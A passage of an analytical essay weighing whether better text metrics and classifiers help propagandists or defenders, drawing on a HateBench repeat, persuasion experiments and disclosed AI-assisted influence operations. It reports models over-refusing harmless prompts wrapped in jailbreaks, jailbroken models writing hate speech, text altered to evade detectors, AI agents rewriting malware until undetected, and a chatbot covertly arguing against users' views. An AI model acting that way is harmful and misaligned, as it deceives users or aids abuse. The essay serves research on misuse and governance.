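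The four older open models provide a useful check on the method because Becker and colleagues used the same versions as the original study, so the models can't have become more hateful. Most of the difference probably comes from the labeling. Shen and colleagues had people label every text, whereas Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to label nearly all of theirs. When GPT-5-mini relabeled the original texts, it labeled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Shen and colleagues didn't release the texts they had counted as refusals, so Becker and colleagues couldn't work out why the number of refusals fell so far.

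GPT-5-mini tends to find too much hatred, yet it found none in GPT-4's new texts. This bias makes the results for OpenAI's models more convincing.

GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS probably refused nearly every prompt that was negative or inside a jailbreak. Only 306 of the 1,836 prompts were neither, and the two models gave 315 and 316 harmless answers. If most of those answers were to the 306 prompts, the models also refused many harmless requests because they came with a jailbreak. Both jailbreaks date from the original study, so these results don't show how the models would respond to newer ones.

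Newer models don't generally refuse more often. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced hateful text for 68 percent of its prompts and refused six times. An attacker can download it. An attacker can also download GPT-OSS and try to train away its refusals, the threat Feng and colleagues want to defend against.

### Who gains more

An attacker usually doesn't need a classifier. At ten seconds per text, a person can read fifty drafts and pick the most hateful in about eight minutes. A company that receives a million posts a day would need almost 2,800 hours to read each day's posts at that rate. As with the tool that inserts negations into sentences, the attacker mainly gains speed, whereas the company can't screen its posts without automatic scores.

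An attacker needs automatic scores to train a generator, but many scorers are already available. Shen and colleagues found 62 English hate speech detectors on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with almost 99,000 downloads in one month. General-purpose models can also detect hate speech. GPT-5-mini, given only written instructions, had an F1 of 0.865 on the original texts, slightly above the best dedicated detector. Another classifier therefore gives attackers little they don't already have. It may give defenders more, because they have to score enormous numbers of texts, and a small, cheap classifier is better suited to that than a large language model.

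Most attackers also have to get their text past a detector, and there a more accurate classifier works against them. They need text that people find hateful and the detector doesn't flag. Shen and colleagues found that deliberately altered hateful text got past the detectors most of the time, including detectors whose workings are secret. In Becker and colleagues' repeat, success rates against OpenAI's newer detector were about five percentage points lower than against the old one. (The version they tested dates from September 2024, before HateBench came out, so publishing the weaknesses can't explain the improvement, although a private warning might.)

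Better classifiers help attackers train hateful text generators, but they also make it harder to post hateful text on moderated platforms. Producing hateful text is already easy, and getting it in front of people is harder, so defenders probably gain more from better hate speech classifiers. Attackers could gain more when people can't judge the harm by reading, as with the toxicity of a molecule or the persuasiveness of an argument, because the scorer then gives them knowledge they lack.

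### A description, a dataset or a working classifier

What attackers and defenders gain also depends on what the researchers release. A written description of a detector's performance mostly helps defenders. Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians, so Google can see where it needs better data. An attacker learns much less, since a low F1 can come from false alarms as well as from missed hate speech. The table of refusals does show which model to download for writing abuse, but anyone could find that out in an afternoon by trying a few models.

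A labeled dataset is useful to both attackers and defenders. The 3,641 hateful texts in HateBench add almost nothing to what an attacker can find online. The labels are more useful. Two or three people judged every text, so a company can use the labels to test or retrain its detector on groups that older datasets leave out, such as refugees. But somebody can also use labels to build a scorer, and it doesn't take many. Ziegler and colleagues got about the same results from 5,000 human comparisons as from 20,000. A team that publishes several thousand labeled texts therefore withholds little by keeping the classifier it trained on them private.

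Becker and colleagues restrict access to their data and code, which seems sensible because a serious researcher loses little by having to ask. But it matters which parts a team restricts. The materials released with the original HateBench study included the code for getting hateful text past detectors but not the code for building the dataset and testing the detectors, which Becker and colleagues had to recreate. Releasing the dataset and testing code and withholding the evasion code would have been better for defenders.

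A working classifier is the most useful tool for both attackers and defenders. Anyone who downloads one can use it as a training reward, or check posts against it before publishing them, without anyone else knowing. A developer who offers it only as an online service can limit the number of requests and close suspicious accounts. This may slow down training, but it protects less well against evasion, since the secret detectors in HateBench failed too.

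Openly releasing a classifier for ordinary hate speech is usually the better choice, because attackers have dozens of alternatives and small platforms may not be able to pay for a service. The case for open release is weaker for a classifier that recognizes correct instructions for making a weapon, because few people could check such instructions themselves. Shevlane and colleagues' caution about datasets also applies to this kind of classifier.

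## Whether text quality limits hate speech and disinformation

A better metric helps a hate speech or disinformation campaign only if better text would help it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues wrote that many harmful activities depend on people who can write well enough, and that a language model's potential for misuse grows as its text improves. In one of their tests, readers could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

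They described a second limit, the time needed to check the output. If a disinformation bot writes nonsense in one post out of a hundred, someone has to read every post to catch it. At ten seconds each, 10,000 posts would take about 28 hours. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues took a similar view in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM. The best models wrote realistic headlines supporting a given claim, but the practical question was whether they could do this reliably without a person editing the results.

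A metric that caught the nonsense would have eased that limit, so better metrics may have been more useful to a propagandist in 2020 than they are now. Text from today's generators seldom needs that check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to fill about 70 fake news sites. The agency's prompts specified a fixed format, exact lengths and three or four internal links per article, so that software could publish the results automatically. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified got little visible response.

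So the agency had fluent text that needed little editing, and it still found few readers. This isn't a full test, because Anthropic intervened before the network had time to build an audience. But it is a reason to look at the other things a campaign has to do.

### The stages of a campaign

A disinformation campaign involves at least five kinds of work, and a scorer is more useful for some than for others.

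| Stage | The work | What a scorer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | Producing posts, articles or forged documents | Discard drafts that are incoherent or off the point |
| Choosing messages | Deciding which claim and wording to use on which audience | Predict which draft will persuade people or get shared |
| Running accounts | Inventing people and keeping platforms from removing them | Flag posts that look automated |
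| Distribution | Getting the text in front of readers | Predict which article an editor will accept |
| Being believed | Overcoming readers' doubts and existing opinions | Nothing further once the text is out |

A story that reaches A readers and convinces a share p of them convinces A × p people. In the earlier example of a false story, p was 20 percent for a random draft, 22 percent with the weaker scorer and 24 percent with the better one. If fake accounts show the story to 200 people, the propagandist gains four more believers by using the better scorer instead of the weaker one. Moving a random draft from those accounts to an outlet with 20,000 readers gains 3,960.

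Better text always helps in this formula, because the number of believers rises in proportion to p. But the absolute gain depends on the size of the audience. A propagandist who already has 20,000 readers gets 400 extra believers from the better scorer. State broadcasters therefore have more to gain from a good scorer than networks of fake accounts do.

The formula treats A and p as independent, which is sometimes wrong. An editor may reject a badly written article, and readers may share a gripping one, so quality can also increase the audience.

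### Marginal risk and three kinds of evidence

Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what people could do without it. To estimate it, researchers must compare the tool with a malicious person's best alternative. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) give an example from biology in *The PPOu Framework*. Students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but the study didn't test whether the students could have learned as much from Google. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear-cut results.

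Goldstein and Sastry's framework has three stages:

- Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all.
- Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does so, compared with the alternatives.
- Observed use is whether malicious people actually use it that way, along with who they are and how often they do it.

Much of the research on AI and disinformation concerns whether misuse is plausible. Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, gave three chatbots 600 prompts asking for text in support of 50 false claims. Each chatbot had to play a fiction writer, an influencer, an information operations officer or a member of a Russian troll farm. When Schlicht asked whether the claims were true, the chatbots rejected the claim or declined to answer in 149 cases out of 150, but they could still be prompted to write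 text supporting many of the same claims. This shows that the tools could produce disinformation, but not that anyone would read it. Schlicht also cites later evidence that AI-assisted operations had a limited effect on the 2024 US elections.

On performance, Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered letters written by a language model only a few percent less often than letters written by people. Distribution was easy here because legislators' offices read their mail. Someone faking letters from voters could benefit from better text more directly than someone running a fake news site.

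People can use a technology differently from how experts expect. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat turned out to be criminals who used encryption to hide.

The same three stages apply to metrics. It is clearly plausible that someone would use a metric to choose between drafts, and how well this works depends on the metric. In the 2025 persuasion experiment, a purpose-built reward model made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. With 12 drafts of the false story, the modest improvement reported for *DiffScore* would add only 0.12 points, even if the metric measured persuasiveness itself. That is 24 more believers among 20,000 readers, or about 7 if the metric measures only good writing and the correlation is 0.3, as assumed earlier. Among 200 readers, either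 gain is less than one person.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

The best case that text quality matters comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

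The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For a follow-up, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
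| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from length and speed rather than better sentences. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead fell to 0.0 points, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

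This is awkward for the idea that a metric of good writing would help a propagandist much. As in the 2025 experiment, a simple instruction to use more facts would do, with no scorer needed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier experiments, where the factual richness of replies mattered more than personalization or the size of the model. (It also cites a study in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile did work better, so the question of personalization is still open.)

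The advantage also depends on a long exchange. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid to take part. A propagandist who posts 50-word comments writes at about the length where the AI only tied with skilled humans.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. AI's effect therefore extends beyond survey answers to donations, but it fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

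### What happens when nobody raises the subject

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to one of three groups for eight more weeks. The first group kept the normal chatbot. The second group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, without disclosing this. The third group used the normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

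Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, covert argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point figure is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7), but the difference between the two methods is clear.

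Poor writing can't explain the gap. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate survey experiment, one open conversation with either model moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation. The difficulty was getting people to see the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention.

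The argument's rarity explains only part of the tenfold difference. Among people who received the argument because they were in the covert group, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey.

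The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did no extra training, so a scorer might have made the covert messages more persuasive. In the 2025 experiment, the reward model raised one small model's persuasiveness by about half. The same proportional gain here would raise the covert effect to 0.05 standard deviations, about a seventh of the effect of one open conversation.

An ordinary quality scorer might even have worked against persuasion. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert conversations, generated an openly persuasive reply to each, and used a general reward model to compare it with the covert reply. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A company that chose replies by predicted user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the more persuasive kind. Even users of the covert version were more likely than the control group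 to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

The experiment is limited as evidence about propaganda because a company that runs a chatbot already has an audience, which most propagandists lack, and because the participants knew they were in a study. Many Americans also have no firm opinion on basic income, so Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a heated election. They still warn that a shift of this size could matter in a close election.

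### What recent campaigns achieved

Investigators noticed that distribution mattered well before these experiments. In 2024, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that AI helped influence operations produce more text and better translations but didn't solve their main problem, which was getting that text in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

The campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in 2026 mostly fit that description. Both companies rate campaigns from one to six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far the content spreads beyond the operators' own accounts.

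| Campaign | Main way of reaching people | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese-linked posts about US data centers and tariffs | Fake accounts, mainly on X | 1 |
| The French agency's news sites | Its own sites and fake X accounts | 2 |
| A commercial election platform in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | 3 |
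| A Russian campaign in Latin America | A front organization and news outlets | 5 |

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers the Russian campaign and a separate Iranian one. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a supposed research center and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of the center's published work seems to have been these employees' own research. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

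The Russian campaign was the first OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russians using its models to write campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The campaign in the table that reached furthest thus seems to have relied relatively little on generated text, though the quality of the writing probably did matter for forged leaks, which have to look genuine.

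The Iranian campaign allows a rough comparison between articles and comments produced by the same operators. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles, which they pitched to real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across the Russian and Iranian efforts, stories placed in established outlets apparently reached more people than fake accounts did.

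Distribution is the obvious explanation, but the articles had also been polished more, and an editor had to accept them. This is the best evidence in the 2026 cases that text quality can help a campaign reach people. A scorer that predicted which pitches an editor would accept could help such an operator, but it would do little for the comments. In an earlier campaign, OpenAI found thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook, and none of those it identified got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

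People who run influence operations can also copy impressive text instead of generating it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, much of the academic work on the institute's website appears to be copied and credited to the wrong people. Three of the Council's current or former experts were listed as affiliates but had never heard of the institute. Because operators can copy text, a better generator adds little to what they can do, and a better evaluation metric adds even less.

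A wide reach doesn't prove that a campaign changed anyone's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The companies also choose which cases to publish and assign the ratings themselves.

### Whether operators score their own messages

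There appears to be no documented case of an influence operator using a model to score or select its own messages. The evidence so far covers only whether a propagandist could plausibly run a scorer over many drafts and how well such scorers perform.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the nearest case. Operators at what was probably a private Chinese company wrote a Facebook strategy that included repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, supported by paid advertising. This testing selects messages, but the scores come from real users' reactions. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views, and also let the operator set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million. An operator who delivers fake views has little reason to care whether the text persuades anyone.

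Malicious users run automatic tests when the result is quick and clear. Anthropic describes Russian-speaking hackers whose AI agents checked whether security software detected their malware, then rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. A propagandist has no such test for persuasion, because changes of opinion are slow and hard to observe, but a good persuasion scorer would provide one.

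Researchers have already used scorers in this way. Velez and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each mention of basic income sounded natural or forced. Their software deleted a reply's last paragraph before the user saw it if that paragraph contained a mention judged forced. Schlicht used GPT-4o to help score how harmful each piece of disinformation was. Pieces earned extra points for naming well-known people or organizations and for omitting a disclaimer. About a quarter of the scores needed correcting, often because the instructions left out one of the rules. A propagandist could use either method with hardly any changes.

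The lack of documented cases is moderately good evidence about people who use ChatGPT or Claude, since the company could see a request to rank fifty false stories. It is much weaker evidence about people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes Chinese models that operators can run locally.

### Hate speech

Disinformation has to convince somebody to work, but a hateful message can hurt its recipient even if it is misspelled and convinces nobody.

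Distribution is easier too, because a harasser can reply directly to the target's posts. The operators in OpenAI's June cases asked ChatGPT for short insults to post at the X account of Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, which hindered the operators more than poor prose would have. Other models rarely refuse, as the repeat of the HateBench study found. A second group of accounts requested large batches of short comments, specifying the number, a maximum length and a colloquial tone. Some of these comments were built on anti-Jewish tropes, such as the claim that "Jewish capital" manipulates public opinion. A metric that detects slight differences in the quality of summaries would not help with this kind of work.

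Hate speech probably does more harm through volume than through polish. A person can write one insult in a few seconds, but a thousand a day can drive someone off a platform, and a text generator can produce that many without a tool to score their quality.

Some hate speech does depend on being believed. An article claiming that a minority is plotting against the country has to go through the same stages as any other disinformation. The Iranian operations in Anthropic's account included aggressive material against the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. A scorer that predicted persuasion could help make such material more persuasive. How much it would help is unknown because the persuasion experiments covered policy questions and charitable giving, and few ethics boards would let researchers try to make participants hate a group.

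## How authors and conferences weigh benefit against misuse

Most researchers who weigh the benefits of a metric against its misuse do so in a short passage that a conference requires. The requirement has changed several times since 2020, and other researchers have studied more than 3,000 of these passages.

### What conferences ask for

In 2020, NeurIPS told authors to include a statement of their paper's broader impact and to "discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count toward the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the instructions were contradictory, because the organizers wrote that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. Researchers who did theoretical work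 and foresaw no effects could copy a ready-made sentence: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

A year later, the organizers replaced the statement with a checklist, because authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility, as Ashurst, Hine and colleagues report in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). One question was whether the paper discussed negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted toward the page limit, though each paper got an extra page for this and other new requirements.

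NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist, but not a separate section on impact. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS also asks researchers to say whether their approach could help someone influence political processes or "promote hate speech or abuse". The code makes no exception for remote possibilities, whereas the checklist covers only harms to which the work has a direct path. A metric can help someone choose between deceptive texts, so a strict reader of the code would expect metric papers to mention this even where the checklist lets them omit it.

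The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has its own rules. ACL 2021's *Ethics FAQ* included questions about annotators' pay, approval by an ethics board and which speakers a dataset represents, and gave separate advice for papers on applications. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced a single checklist to replace the separate ones for ethics and reproducibility. NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* describes the checklist as largely based on the one from NeurIPS.

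The current version of the Responsible NLP Checklist includes the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" and lists disinformation first among harmful uses. Authors may answer no if they explain why, but ACL Rolling Review rejects without review any paper that systematically omits these explanations. Completed checklists used to be visible only to reviewers, but EMNLP began publishing them with accepted papers under ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

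The checklist also lists dual use as something for authors to consider, in a broader sense than either definition given earlier. This sense includes benefits as well as harms, and covers technology that works correctly, technology that gives wrong results, and misuse. Nearly every effect of a metric therefore counts as dual use, so an author could discuss the subject at length without mentioning propagandists.

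ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* lists failure to consider harmful applications among the problems reviewers may raise. But the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* say that a dataset on misinformation does not need an ethics review merely because someone might misuse it. By that standard, an ordinary text metric would hardly ever need one.

### What authors write

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. The average length was 169 words and the median 138. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for papers on applications. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, which discusses misuse in detail. Statements in the 35 papers on language processing were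 longer than average, at 340 words, or 223 without the GPT-3 paper.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors emphasized good outcomes over bad ones. Words for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words for "negative" 3.6 times. The researchers call this count a crude proxy, since a sentence about using a method in healthcare can describe a benefit without containing any word for "positive".

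Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and sorted them by theme. Efficiency came up in 30 percent, bias and fairness in 24 percent, and privacy in 19 percent. Effects on the media, including misinformation, came up in only 6 percent (18 statements), and at least one of those presented the work as a way to detect fake news. Most NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with text or images that could deceive anyone, so the low figure doesn't prove that researchers neglected the risk.

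Some authors did not mention harm, and others denied it ("no one is put at disadvantage from this research"). Scialom and colleagues acknowledged that malicious people could use their technology for fake news, impersonation and deceit. Biggs and colleagues argued that their method was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology "already available to anyone", because it improved on existing capabilities without adding a radically new one.

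That last argument, about marginal risk, can be a good one. But it is in tension with the rest of a typical paper, where the author argues that the new method is a worthwhile improvement on the old ones. Both claims can be true if the improvement is small, or if it matters mainly to legitimate users. An author who relies on the argument should say which of these conditions holds.

Studies of ACL papers are more relevant to text metrics. Benotti and Blackburn (2022) classified 90 ethics statements from ACL 2021 by whether they mentioned benefits, harms, and harms that fall disproportionately on marginalized groups. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) built a much larger collection, EthiCon, for *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*. They searched 3,357 papers from 2022 and 4,691 from 2023 for sections with "ethics" or "ethical" in the heading, and found 480 and 1,100 statements. The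 share of papers with such a section rose from about 14 to 23 percent, though the search will have missed some statements.

More than a third of the papers with statements named no ethical issue, which doesn't mean the researchers had considered misuse and dismissed it. The most common statement was a general disclaimer, for example that the work follows the ACL's code of ethics or that annotators were paid fairly. The concerns named most often were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact. Misinformation came up more often in 2023 than in 2022, possibly because language models had become more widely available.

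Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried using four language models to list the concerns in each statement, which would make newer counts much less work. They compared the models' lists with their own using BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, and average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87. But the models often overlooked negation. When one statement began "We do not foresee any significant harm", a Llama model listed "significant harm" as a concern. A count that relied on such a model would overstate researchers' concern.

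The most recent large count covers reviewers' objections rather than authors' statements. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found that the number of papers reviewers flagged for ethical concerns at ICLR, another machine learning conference, rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR also received several times as many papers by 2026, so the share flagged grew much less.

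### The risks that metric researchers name

The three risks listed in *DiffScore* (over-reliance, gaming and inherited bias) all arise because the metric is imperfect. If it agreed perfectly with careful readers, nobody could game it and optimizing for the score would do no harm. By contrast, the worry about hate speech and disinformation is that a metric becomes more useful to propagandists as it improves.

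Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should consider harms from technology that is "functioning correctly", from wrong results, and from misuse. Lai and colleagues mention no harms from technology that works, only benefits.

They recommend using the metric alongside human judgment, which is good advice for preventing gaming and over-reliance but does nothing to stop a propagandist from misusing it. Asked separately about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, they answered, "The paper poses no such risks." That seems right, since the question concerns high risks and anyone can already download the kind of model they used.

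Liu, Zhao and colleagues also warn of misuse through over-reliance. They say someone could cite the mathematical bounds in their mostly theoretical paper, *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), to certify a system as reliable instead of testing it.

Researchers have an incentive to focus on such risks. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that authors may concentrate on minor dangers, or on those that don't threaten their own interests. Every metric can be gamed to some extent, so admitting it doesn't hurt a paper, and the obvious remedy is more research on metrics. But a few examples can't show how common this is, and neither can EthiCon, because Karamolegkou and colleagues did not record each paper's subject area.

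### What researchers say when asked

Surveys can capture opinions that researchers leave out of their papers. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers about misuse from April to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 256 people who opened the survey, 48 finished it. Respondents rated how vulnerable the tasks they worked on were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Generation averaged 3.8, and the area "Resources and Evaluation" averaged 3.1. Respondents associated evaluation with the harms of surveillance, manipulation and "ethics washing" (using ethical language to improve an image).

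The ranking is consistent with the idea that metrics are less directly linked to harm than generators, but it is very weak evidence for it. An area's average could be based on as few as three answers. With that few in each area and a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8, which is larger than the difference itself. Each area also had its own raters, who may have used the scale differently, and the evaluation category included people who build datasets.

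About 77 percent of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8 percent, took no steps to prevent misuse. Another 22.7 percent tried to choose tasks they thought were hard to misuse. These percentages are consistent with 14 and 10 answers out of 44, so a few people probably skipped the question. Even if the 44 had been a random sample, the share taking no steps could plausibly be from 20 to 47 percent.

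The survey respondents weren't a random sample. People who care about misuse are more likely to finish a survey about it, which would make the field look more careful than it is. Not everyone who finished was sympathetic, though, and one wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Almost all respondents worked in Europe or North America.

A later survey asked specifically about text generation. In October 2024, after the ACL's board had asked its special interest groups about dual use, van Miltenburg sent it to a mailing list of 400 to 500 researchers in the field. Only 23 replied, about 5 percent, and the report gives no counts for most answers, so the survey can show that a view exists in the field but not how common it is.

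Respondents named large-scale disinformation as a harm and better ways to evaluate output as one remedy. None of the harms in the report comes from evaluation research. The closest is a flood of web pages written to rank highly in search engines. Their publishers optimize text against the search engine's ranking, as a propagandist could optimize text against an automatic scorer.

Two respondents questioned the point of the survey. One called it "ridiculous" to ask about the negative effects of language generation, since the same question could apply to matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg replied that academics hold a privileged position and should consider how their work influences society. This doesn't answer the respondent's familiar point that people can misuse any tool.

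### Four ways to resolve the question

Authors who address misuse usually deny the risk, acknowledge it, judge that the benefits outweigh it, or restrict what they release. Each of these responses needs a different kind of support.

Denials of negative impact are often short. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which tests whether AI can check scientific papers, answers the NeurIPS question with "We don't see negative societal impact in this work." It gives no reason, although someone who wanted to discredit a scientist might well want a tool that finds mistakes. *TALES* (2025), a set of text adventure games for testing how AI agents reason, marks the question as not applicable. Its explanation rules out direct effects but allows for "second-hand outcomes" from new methods of evaluation. Metrics might slowly aid misuse through such outcomes, so this is only a partial denial.

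*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* instead acknowledges that people could misuse more capable reasoning models, and adds that any path from the paper to such misuse is indirect. The facts are much the same as in *TALES*, but this statement is more informative because it gives both the possible harm and the reason for thinking it remote.

The researchers who built the negation-aware metric judged that the benefits of releasing their tool for inserting and removing "not" outweighed the risk of misuse, but they did not quantify either.

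Restricting release is the only measure that changes what a malicious person can get. In one EthiCon statement, researchers promise to share a dataset only with people who sign an agreement. Becker and colleagues limited access to their data and code on hate speech. Kaffee and colleagues warn that such limits can also keep out legitimate users.

| Outcome | Example | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
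| Deny the risk | *TALES* | Reasons to think that no one could do harm with the work |
| Acknowledge the risk | *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* | A plausible route from the work to the harm |
| Judge that benefits outweigh it | The negation tool | Estimates of both, even rough ones |
| Restrict release | Becker and colleagues' data | Reasons to think that attackers lose more than researchers |

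The outcomes can overlap. A team might acknowledge a risk, decide that publishing the paper is worth it, and keep the trained model private.

### A checklist applied to two scorers

Kaffee and colleagues wrote eight questions, C1 to C8, for conferences to add to their existing checklists. Suppose one team has built a translation metric similar to COMET, and another has built a reward model that predicts which reply will change a person's political opinion. The teams could reasonably answer as follows.

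| Question | Translation metric | Persuasion reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1. Did you state the intended use? | Yes, comparing translation systems | Yes, measuring how persuasive AI can become |
| C2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes, to improve translation of intercepted messages | Possibly, since the training data records people's opinions |
| C3. Could it have military uses? | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, in psychological operations |
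| C4. Could someone use it to harm or oppress a group? | Yes, to choose the most fluent translation of hateful text | Yes, to choose the most convincing attack on a minority |
| C5. Could someone use it to manipulate people? | Yes, to improve translated propaganda | Yes, directly |
| C6. Did you use available resources to limit misuse? | A license stating the intended use | Restricted access to the model and its data |
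| C7. Did your institution train you on misuse? | Depends on the institution | Depends on the institution |
| C8. Did an ethics board review it for dual use? | Probably not | Perhaps only for the treatment of participants |

The answers to C2 through C5 are nearly the same for both scorers, although the reward model is far more suitable for propaganda. The questions are about whether someone *can* use the work for harm, and with a little imagination the answer is almost always yes. The respondent who mentioned the kitchen sink complained about this problem.

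The teams could distinguish the two cases by also considering how much each scorer contributes. *DiffScore*'s improvement on translations is so small that it would barely help someone choosing among a dozen drafts. A persuasion reward model can measurably change opinions, and it learns from information about people's reactions that ordinary metrics don't provide.

With those amounts included, the first team could release its metric and mention translated propaganda in a sentence. The second team would have good reason to publish its findings but withhold the model and the conversations that someone could use to train another. It would also need to be careful with C8, because ACL Rolling Review tells authors that an ethics board's approval doesn't remove the need to discuss effects on society. The board may have considered only whether the participants were treated properly.

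Kaffee and colleagues call checklists a "starting point" and don't claim that theirs can settle a decision. Their checklist is most useful for raising questions that researchers would otherwise not ask. For example, a translation team may never have considered that its system could be used to translate intercepted messages.

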